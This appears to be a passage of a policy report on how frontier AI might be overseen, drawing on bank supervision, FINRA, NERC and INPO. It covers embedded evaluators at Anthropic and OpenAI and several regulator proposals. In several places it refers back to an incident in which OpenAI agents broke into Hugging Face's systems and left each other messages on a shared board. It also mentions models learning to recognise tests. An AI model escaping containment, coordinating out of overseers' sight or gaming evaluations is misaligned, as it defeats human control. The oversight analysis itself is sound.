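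The bill has not passed. In September 2026 Hawley announced a separate liability bill that would make companies pay for harm done by agents they designed recklessly, on the principle of "if you break it, you pay for it", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. This would encourage developers to take care without requiring officials to decide what a safe model is. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that liability is not enough for the worst cases, because nobody could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and calls for licensing as well. American medicine already combines the two, since a drug company with FDA approval can still be sued over harm its drug does.

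## Central banks and financial market regulators

A drug regulator has most of its power before a product goes on sale, while a bank supervisor does most of its work after a bank opens. This is because banks change what they lend and how they borrow every day, and a safe bank can become unsafe within months. Frontier AI developers change at least as fast. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent.

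### How examiners supervise a large bank

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, assigns a permanent team of examiners to each of the largest banking groups. Like the nuclear inspectors who work at power plants, they monitor one company all year. The bank must give them access to its records, and they read its internal risk reports, question its managers and examine particular subjects in depth, such as how it values its loans.

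American supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay out cash at short notice) and sensitivity to market prices. Neither the supervisors nor the bank may publish these ratings, because a bad one could make depositors rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. AI developers have no depositors, so this reason for secrecy doesn't apply. An AI oversight body would still have to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

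The Fed also runs stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In 2025 it tested 22 banks against a scenario in which unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third. The result determines how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, the Fed adds those 4 percentage points and an allowance for dividends to the basic minimum of 4.5%, so the bank must hold at least 8.5% in normal times.

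An AI supervisor could copy this with a drill. It would plant a harmless "escaped" agent in a developer's systems and measure how long staff took to notice and stop it. It would then limit how many agents the company could run until its staff responded faster. In July, OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start by privately telling the bank in writing to fix it, immediately if the problem is urgent. If the bank is slow, the Fed can negotiate a private agreement, then issue a public and legally binding order, fine the bank or remove its executives. In 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The cap lasted until June 2025. Wells Fargo stayed open throughout, which makes the cap a good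 model for AI. A supervisor could freeze the amount of computing power a developer uses for internal agents while its existing products stayed on sale.

Examiners who spend years with one bank can become too close to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong in its supervision. He found that examiners deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

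### Who pays, and who asks the questions

Britain divides financial regulation between two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
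| Federal Reserve | 24,000, most of them not supervisors | $6.5 billion, excluding the cost of banknotes | Mostly interest on the bonds it owns |
| PRA | 1,500 | Over £300 million | Fees from the firms it supervises |
| FCA | 5,000 | Nearly £800 million | Fees from about 42,000 firms |

None of the three needs an annual vote of the legislature to pay its staff, but this protects them only from the legislature. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced that she would cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30%, to around 350, by the end of 2026. Congress had no part in the decision. An AI body would own no bonds, so it couldn't fund itself as the Fed does, and the British fees are a more useful precedent. The FCA sets its fees after a public consultation. It keeps only enough of the money from fines to cover its enforcement costs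 and passes the rest to the Treasury, which removes a temptation to fine companies to balance its budget.

Parliament has set objectives for both British bodies in law. The PRA must promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises. The FCA must protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and promote competition. Since 2023 both have also had a secondary objective to help Britain's economy grow and compete internationally. They pursue it while advancing their main objectives and may not sacrifice safety for it. But ministers can cite this statutory objective when they want looser rules, and they send both bodies formal letters about the government's economic policy.

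Parliament can measure the regulators against these objectives. The House of Commons Treasury Committee questions their leaders in public several times a year, and a House of Lords committee set up in 2024 does similar work. The FCA must investigate and report on its own serious failures, and the Treasury can order an independent inquiry. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable legal duty.

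### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

In April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that harshly criticized the supervision he was in charge of. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and almost none had led to stronger action. Supervisors rated its management satisfactory through years of very fast growth. They downgraded it in the summer of 2022 and began drafting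 a private agreement to make it improve, but more than seven months later they still hadn't finished.

Barr gave several reasons. A 2018 law and the Fed's own later rules had lightened supervision of banks of this size. Staff told his reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. When the bank outgrew one category of supervision in 2021, a new and larger team took over and spent months learning about the bank. The 2022 stress test wouldn't have helped, because its scenario was a recession in which interest rates fell.

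OpenAI's staff behaved similarly in June, when they saw the alarm and let the evaluation continue. Putting more people inside a developer won't help much if their findings go unresolved. A founding law could set a timetable for escalation. For example, a serious finding still open after 30 days would become a formal order unless the head of the body signed a written explanation for waiting. This would produce some unnecessary orders, but the examiner would no longer need to persuade a cautious superior each time.

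### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold "mini-bonds", high-interest loans from members of the public to the company. About 11,600 people held £237 million of these bonds when the company collapsed in January 2019. A High Court judge found in 2024 that it had been a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones.

The FCA had authorised the company in 2016 to carry out some regulated activities, such as advising businesses on finance. The company did not need authorisation to issue its own mini-bonds, but its advertisements mentioned its FCA status, and many investors took this as a sign that the bonds were safe.

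The Treasury ordered an inquiry under Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, who reported in 2020. She concluded that the FCA had supervised the company too narrowly. FCA staff concentrated on the regulated activities and paid little attention to the unregulated business that brought in nearly all the money, although the FCA had the power to consider the company as a whole. A financial adviser wrote to warn the FCA as early as 2015. When people rang the FCA's call centre with suspicions, some staff reassured them that the company was authorised. One department repeatedly made the company correct misleading advertisements, but nobody asked what the pattern meant.

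An AI body could fail in the same way if its staff checked a developer's public chatbot thoroughly but ignored its internal research agents. The law should therefore let examiners investigate a danger anywhere in the company, even where the licensing rules cover only part of its business. It should also regulate how developers advertise their supervision, because customers may read "independent evaluators work in our offices" as a guarantee, even if no evaluator has given one.

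Gloster also held three executives responsible for failings in their areas, including Andrew Bailey, who had run the FCA for most of this period. The FCA had spent several years telling banks that a named person must answer for each part of the business. Bailey, by then governor of the Bank of England, had asked Gloster not to attribute responsibility to individuals, and the Treasury Committee questioned both of them in public about the request.

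### Making named executives answerable

That rule is the core of the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A parliamentary commission proposed it after the financial crisis because senior bankers had escaped punishment by arguing that decisions were collective or that nobody had told them what was happening.

Under the regime, the regulators must approve a person before they take a senior post, such as chief executive or head of risk. The firm writes a statement of that person's responsibilities, and most banks must also draw up a map showing that someone is responsible for every important area. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area, but must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The original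 law required managers to show that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began.

The case closest to AI is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them had trouble using their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. It fined him £81,620 in 2023, while TSB itself paid £48.65 million. Regulators have fined few other people under the regime, though lawyers and bankers often argue that it mainly makes managers document and check their decisions more carefully.

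Under such a law, a frontier developer would have to name who was responsible for tasks such as containing agents during hacking tests. After the July attack, the oversight body could have asked whether that person had written down when staff must stop a test, trained the on-call team, and made sure that the people rebuilding the software store on 4 July knew about the agents' message board. A manager who had done all this might escape blame for the attack. The map of responsibilities might be more useful than the fine, since it would show before an accident which tasks had nobody in charge.

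The head of safety could be blamed for decisions that others made. The law should therefore give the head of safety the authority to stop a training run or a test. If the chief executive overruled a stop, the company would have to record the decision, and responsibility would pass to the chief executive.

"Reasonable steps" is also much vaguer for AI than for banking, where centuries of failures have taught people what a careful manager does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An oversight body would have to publish its own list of minimum steps, perhaps starting with the ten practices that the American agencies issued in October, because without one capable people might refuse the job.

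### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for such access, which is that tests just before release come too late to prevent harm done inside the company and miss weaknesses in its monitoring and procedures.

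Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work at the company. The team has six members, with company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The team is not allowed to share what it learns, even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

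OpenAI named its assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table gives the published terms of four of the arrangements. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit.

| Evaluator | Team and period | What it may see | What it may publish |
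|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions but no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of the August risk report | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
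| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected safety tests | Results on released models only, subject to redactions |

METR's work at OpenAI will start with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. METR would choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this closer to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic on testing.

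OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judged the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. In Apollo's assessment, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz is glad that the work is happening at all, and with evaluators he considers credible, which is fair because no law required it.

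The publication rules matter because they limit what the public can learn. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the July attack. If Transluce found something similar in December, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

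#### What inside access has produced so far

METR has published results from an earlier project at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes the project as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR saw training and computing data, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff.

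It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

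METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A bank examiner's opinion of this kind would normally stay confidential.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge how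 far it justifies each deletion.

#### How far the comparison with banking holds

Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic. The largest difference is that an examiner's employer can give banks orders. The Fed can keep its bank ratings secret because it can act on them. METR can only publish, so every redaction reduces its power.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up a veto over METR's findings, but Anthropic can still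 revoke any authority METR has.

Financial conflicts of interest are less of a concern than in many audits. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either.

Staffing is a harder problem. The Fed had about 20 people assigned to Silicon Valley Bank, a far simpler business to understand than an AI company, and they still acted too slowly. After the July attack, two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, found that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

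A law could bring this voluntary arrangement closer to supervision. The oversight body would choose the evaluators, or at least approve them, and a developer could not end their access without the body's consent. The evaluators would report any loss of control directly to the body and send it their complete findings, and its staff would decide whether each redaction in the public version was justified. The evaluators could remain outside government, with the pay and freedom that attract good researchers, while an official with the power to stop a test would read their findings.

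### Jayapal's bank-style charters

A bank in the United States needs a charter before it can open, and Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework of 1 October would apply the same rule to AI companies. Congress would decide whether to charter the largest companies, and a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on the rest. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies would need new approval every ten years.

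Several of her conditions resemble the tools of bank supervision. Executives would sign safety and compliance certificates every quarter, under penalty of perjury. An independent chief safety officer would report to the company's board, which would also need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Government officials and certified nonprofits could test systems already in use, which could give evaluators like METR a legal basis for their work. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and companies would have to maintain the equipment needed to carry it out.

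The perjury rule is stricter than the British regime in one way, because a false signature can be a crime even if no accident follows. But because it punishes lying, a manager who honestly certified a badly run laboratory would not have committed perjury. A duty to take reasonable steps would cover that case, so the two rules would work well together.

Requiring Congress to approve the largest companies is the weakest part of the plan. National banks now get their charters from a specialist agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, under general rules. Congress itself chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, for 20 years. Renewing the charter became a major political fight in 1832, when President Andrew Jackson vetoed it. The bank had meanwhile lent money to members of Congress. Votes on whether to charter OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same kind of lobbying,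 and a company that had annoyed the majority party could lose its charter for reasons unrelated to safety. The new authority should decide all applications under published criteria, and applicants should be able to appeal to the courts.

The framework also covers much more than safety. A chartered company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, or take part in search, social media, retail or banking. Other provisions deal with copyright, surveillance data, union bargaining and a tax whose proceeds would go to Americans as "AI Bonds". Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and sees no reason to treat AI companies differently from banks, drug companies or nuclear plants, which must satisfy public conditions before they can operate. Each provision may have merit, but together they would give a new authority half a dozen unrelated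 jobs in its first year and unite nearly every large technology company against the bill. The quarterly certificates, the safety officer and the right to inspect could pass on their own and would work without a charter.

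## Industry-funded regulators under government supervision

In the United States, a non-profit company, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does most of the day-to-day regulation of stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. Britain's financial regulators are also funded by fees from the firms they supervise, but they are public bodies. During 2026, Google, Demis Hassabis and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, all backed something similar to FINRA for frontier AI.

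### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges regulate themselves under SEC supervision, and it soon let associations of brokers do the same. Most brokers could choose whether to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983, according to *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion piece that favours an AI version of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Now almost any firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and about 4,000 employees. Its budget is $1.3 billion, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). That is more than half the size of the SEC's, and it comes from industry fees. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how they may be spent, according to its report on a board meeting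 (FINRA, 2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority passes most of its fines to the Treasury, which is a cleaner arrangement.

FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC. For a major change, the SEC publishes the text, invites comments and then decides, which often takes a few months. For example, FINRA proposed changes to its underwriting rules on 22 January 2026, and the SEC (2026) was still considering them on 23 April. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can also use this fast track for fees, as it did in May to charge members for a market database (SEC, *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2026). An AI regulator could use a similar fast track to update a test that models had learned to recognise.

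FINRA examines each member at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its Rule 8210 lets staff demand documents and testimony without going to court, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

Brokers have long complained that FINRA uses this power too freely. On 30 June 2026, FINRA released a report by two outside experts with 24 recommendations for its enforcement work. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* lists several that would restrain investigators, such as consulting a firm before sending it a demand and letting a neutral referee rule on the firm's objections. A referee would be a reasonable addition to an AI law, provided rulings were due within days. Consulting the company first would be riskier if investigators suspected it of hiding something.

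FINRA can fine firms, make them repay customers, and suspend or expel them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine ever, partly for misleading customers. A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

One of the worst failures involved a product at the edge of FINRA's mandate. Between 2003 and 2005 FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), received several warnings that Allen Stanford, a Texan financier who owned a member firm, was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities and did not pursue the warnings properly. The fraud collapsed in 2009 and cost investors about $7 billion. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a dangerous model that fell outside its definition of "frontier".

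### Who holds the majority on the board

The most important choice in designing a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is how many board seats the industry gets. NASD once owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, two finance professors showed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, a gap investors paid for on every trade.

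The SEC concluded in August 1996 that NASD had not enforced its rules properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including giving people from outside the industry strong representation on its board.

FINRA's board now has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. The board appoints the others. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but may have had a career in one. Current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and three former senior securities regulators.

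PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* complains that public board members with backgrounds in the financial industry often give the industry extra votes, and that the board seldom includes anyone known mainly for protecting investors. The complaint is fair, although PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors against brokers and so have an interest in a tougher regulator. Someone who spent 30 years at a bank knows where to look for problems but may also think some of them are normal.

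FINRA now wants industry governors to outnumber public governors on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC for permission on 2 November. The request appears to be SR-FINRA-2026-024 in FINRA's *Rule Filings*, a proposal to amend its by-laws and certificate of incorporation. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. A board of 13 could have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The industry governors would then win a vote by seven to six even if the chief executive sided with the public governors. On a board of 20, with ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, the same split would produce a tie.

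The industry could also hold the majority on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict behind the 1996 order, and that professional staff, not board members, decide enforcement cases. The first point is true, but brokers still pay for the regulator and benefit when it is lenient. The second is less reassuring, because a board that controls the budget and chooses the chief executive can influence enforcement without deciding individual cases.

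The public majority came from an agency's order, so the agency can also agree to drop it. A law founding an AI regulator should require a public majority and close the public seats to anyone who has recently worked for a developer.

FINRA is also less accountable than a government agency. It has no inspector general who reports to Congress, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover it. PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* (2026) quotes former SEC commissioner Hester Peirce as saying that FINRA is "not subject to mechanisms comparable to those that hold government regulators accountable". Congress could fix much of this for an AI body by giving it an inspector general and requiring it to publish its decisions.

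### What happened in electricity and nuclear power

Two other American industries have regulated themselves in different ways. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules to prevent blackouts, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants for the companies that run them. The staff and budget figures for both are approximate.

| Body | Members or firms covered | Supervising agency | Are its rules binding? | Staff and annual budget |
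|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Over 3,000 brokerage firms | SEC | Yes | About 4,000; $1.3 billion |
| NERC | Over 1,500 companies and public bodies on the power grid | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Yes, since 2007 | About 250; over $100 million |
| INPO | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant | None | No | Several hundred; about $100 million |

#### NERC and the 2003 blackout

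The electricity industry set up NERC in 1968, after a huge blackout in the north-east, and for almost 40 years its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. The alarm software in the local company's control room had failed, so the operators did not realise what was happening. The outages spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators from both countries found that several companies had broken NERC's voluntary standards, and recommended making the standards binding.

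In 2005, Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the US power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to write them, and the first 83 became binding in June 2007. Fines for a serious violation can now exceed $1 million a day.

If Congress turned voluntary AI safety standards into law, it would have less to make binding than it did with the electric grid. NERC's engineers had been writing standards for decades before Congress acted, and they agreed on what a reliable grid was. The largest AI developers already publish safety frameworks, which makes this route attractive, but developers do not yet agree on how to measure the danger of a model.

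NERC also shows how slow an industry consensus can be. Companies vote on the standards they must obey, and a standard normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. In February 2011, cold weather froze equipment at power plants in Texas and caused blackouts. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter, but NERC issued only a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, plants froze again during a storm in which at least 246 Texans died. Binding cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the first blackouts.

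FERC could have pushed harder, but its powers are limited. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a subject and can reject a poor one, but it can't write its own. The SEC can add to, delete or change FINRA's rules. Thomas would give an AI supervising agency both powers. It could set a deadline for a rule and write the rule itself if the SRO missed the deadline or produced an inadequate one. This is one of the best parts of his design, because the companies would know that stalling could get them a rule they liked less.

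#### INPO and pressure from other companies

Nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at one badly run plant could close all of theirs. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

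INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives hear each other's at a private annual meeting, so a bad grade embarrasses them in front of people whose opinion matters to them. It also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Embarrassing a company does not always make it fix safety problems. The industry-funded Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the company to fix it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988, while the plant was still closed, INPO told the owner's board that its managers had failed, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once the NRC had closed the plant and the owner was losing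 money every day.

AI developers could adopt peer inspections quickly and without a law. Google engineers visiting OpenAI in June might have recognised the agents' message board as a serious warning. But American nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost no business by helping each other. OpenAI would be much less willing to show Google how it trains its models. The inspectors would probably have to be former employees of rival companies or staff of the SRO. Developers would also need to fear a public regulator as much as nuclear companies feared the NRC.

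### The plans for AI

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The Forum was an industry group that included every major frontier developer except xAI, and each company would have had a seat on the SRO's board. Thomas had changed his plan by July, and now wants developers to elect a smaller group of industry governors, so that no company is guaranteed a seat. He also wants independent governors to outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A seat for each company might still be necessary at the start to get the companies to agree.

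A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. Thomas thinks this would produce governors the companies respect. It would also let the companies reject anyone who seemed likely to give them trouble. A deadline would limit this power. If the board had not filled a seat within 60 days, for example, a panel of judges or scientists could choose from the candidates the independents supported.

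His regulator would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass a set of safety tests before use, even if only the developer's staff would use them. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and the supervising agency would impose large fines or suspend a model already in use. Each developer would also name a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee with direct access to the SRO's board. They might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on tests. If the licence remained valid at other companies, an officer would find it easier to refuse to sign.

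#### Google's version

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. The board would combine independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not propose a majority for either. Given FINRA's request in November, the board's balance should not be left to later negotiation.

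At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would confirm to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common standards would begin once those standards existed. Until then, a developer with a weak framework could pass every audit. Auditors would review a fixed set of documents, and the developer could respond with a plan to correct any faults before the report became final. The reports would go only to the FARO.

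Google wants to limit which documents an auditor can see to protect trade secrets, but the limit could hide what the auditor needs to find. A standard file on OpenAI's safety policy in June would probably not have mentioned that its agents were leaving each other messages. The auditor should be able to ask for anything and show sensitive material only to staff with clearance.

Google also lists the American Medical Association as a successful precedent, but it is a poor one. The association writes ethical guidance for doctors, but membership is voluntary and state medical boards issue the licences, so a doctor it expelled could keep working.

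#### Hassabis and the Treasury

Hassabis published his plan in a personal essay in July. Developers would submit models for a 30-day review before release, voluntarily at first. The board would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's most famous prize. He told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of 2026, which now looks almost impossible. Thomas would prefer governors with good judgement and the nerve to challenge companies, and he compares the ideal candidate to an activist investor. A board needs both kinds of governor, but technical staff can explain test results to a governor more easily than they can teach one to challenge a company like Google.

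A few days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs, but it has no experience judging whether a model could help someone make a virus. It would need staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the national laboratories.

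The Washington Examiner reported that the administration was still considering such a body in early September, but the plan has not become policy. Jay Clayton knows the FINRA model well from running the SEC, so the idea could easily return in the report his Super Intelligence Force is preparing.

#### Starting without a law

A voluntary body could begin much sooner. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets companies cooperate for national defence, to protect developers from competition law while they write common tests. Federal departments could then limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the rules CAISI approved. The Washington Examiner piece, whose author works for a public affairs firm, also favours a voluntary start. If Congress later made membership compulsory, the arrangement would expire after five years unless Congress renewed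 it.

A trial period of voluntary membership would let staff learn which tests work before any company has to pass them. But the company that takes the most risks has the most to gain by staying out, and xAI's absence from the Frontier Model Forum shows that a major developer can do so. FINRA's predecessor ran for more than 40 years before Congress made membership compulsory for brokers. An AI law should specify from the start when membership becomes compulsory, perhaps 18 months after the body opens.

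### How much power a private body may have

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Congress can let an agency fill in the details, but under the private nondelegation doctrine, courts are much stricter when it gives power to private people, who may use it against their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry in their district. In 1940 it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices but a government commission decided them. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) are lawful today because they are supposed to work like the second arrangement, with a public agency in charge.

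The supervising agency may need the power to change the private regulator's rules as well as reject them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law empowering the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private regulator, because the government could reject its rules but not change them. Congress soon gave the Federal Trade Commission that power. An AI law that copied FERC's limited power over NERC would invite the same challenge. Appeals courts have since disagreed about the horseracing authority's enforcement powers.

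#### The Alpine Securities case

The case of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, tested the limits of FINRA's power to punish. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm's expulsion for taking customers' money and charging them unreasonable fees, including $5,000 a month to keep an account. FINRA also ordered Alpine to stop these practices while it appealed. FINRA later accused Alpine of violating that order thousands of times and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure.

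FINRA's rules at the time allowed it to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily blocked FINRA from doing so, but let it continue its case against the firm. The judges thought Alpine would probably win on this point, because an expelled firm may be out of business by the time the SEC decides that FINRA was wrong.

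FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to the organisation, according to the Washington Examiner. So far the courts have left most of this model intact. But a private body probably can't impose a penalty that would destroy a company before the government has had a chance to review the penalty.

For AI, this creates a problem with speed. OpenAI's agents had wide access to Hugging Face's systems within a day, and an SRO that had to wait months for an appeal would have acted too late. An official at the supervising agency should be on call to sign a temporary stop order based on the SRO's evidence. The order would come from the government, and the developer could challenge it in court within days. A longer suspension would need a full review first.

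#### Independence from the president

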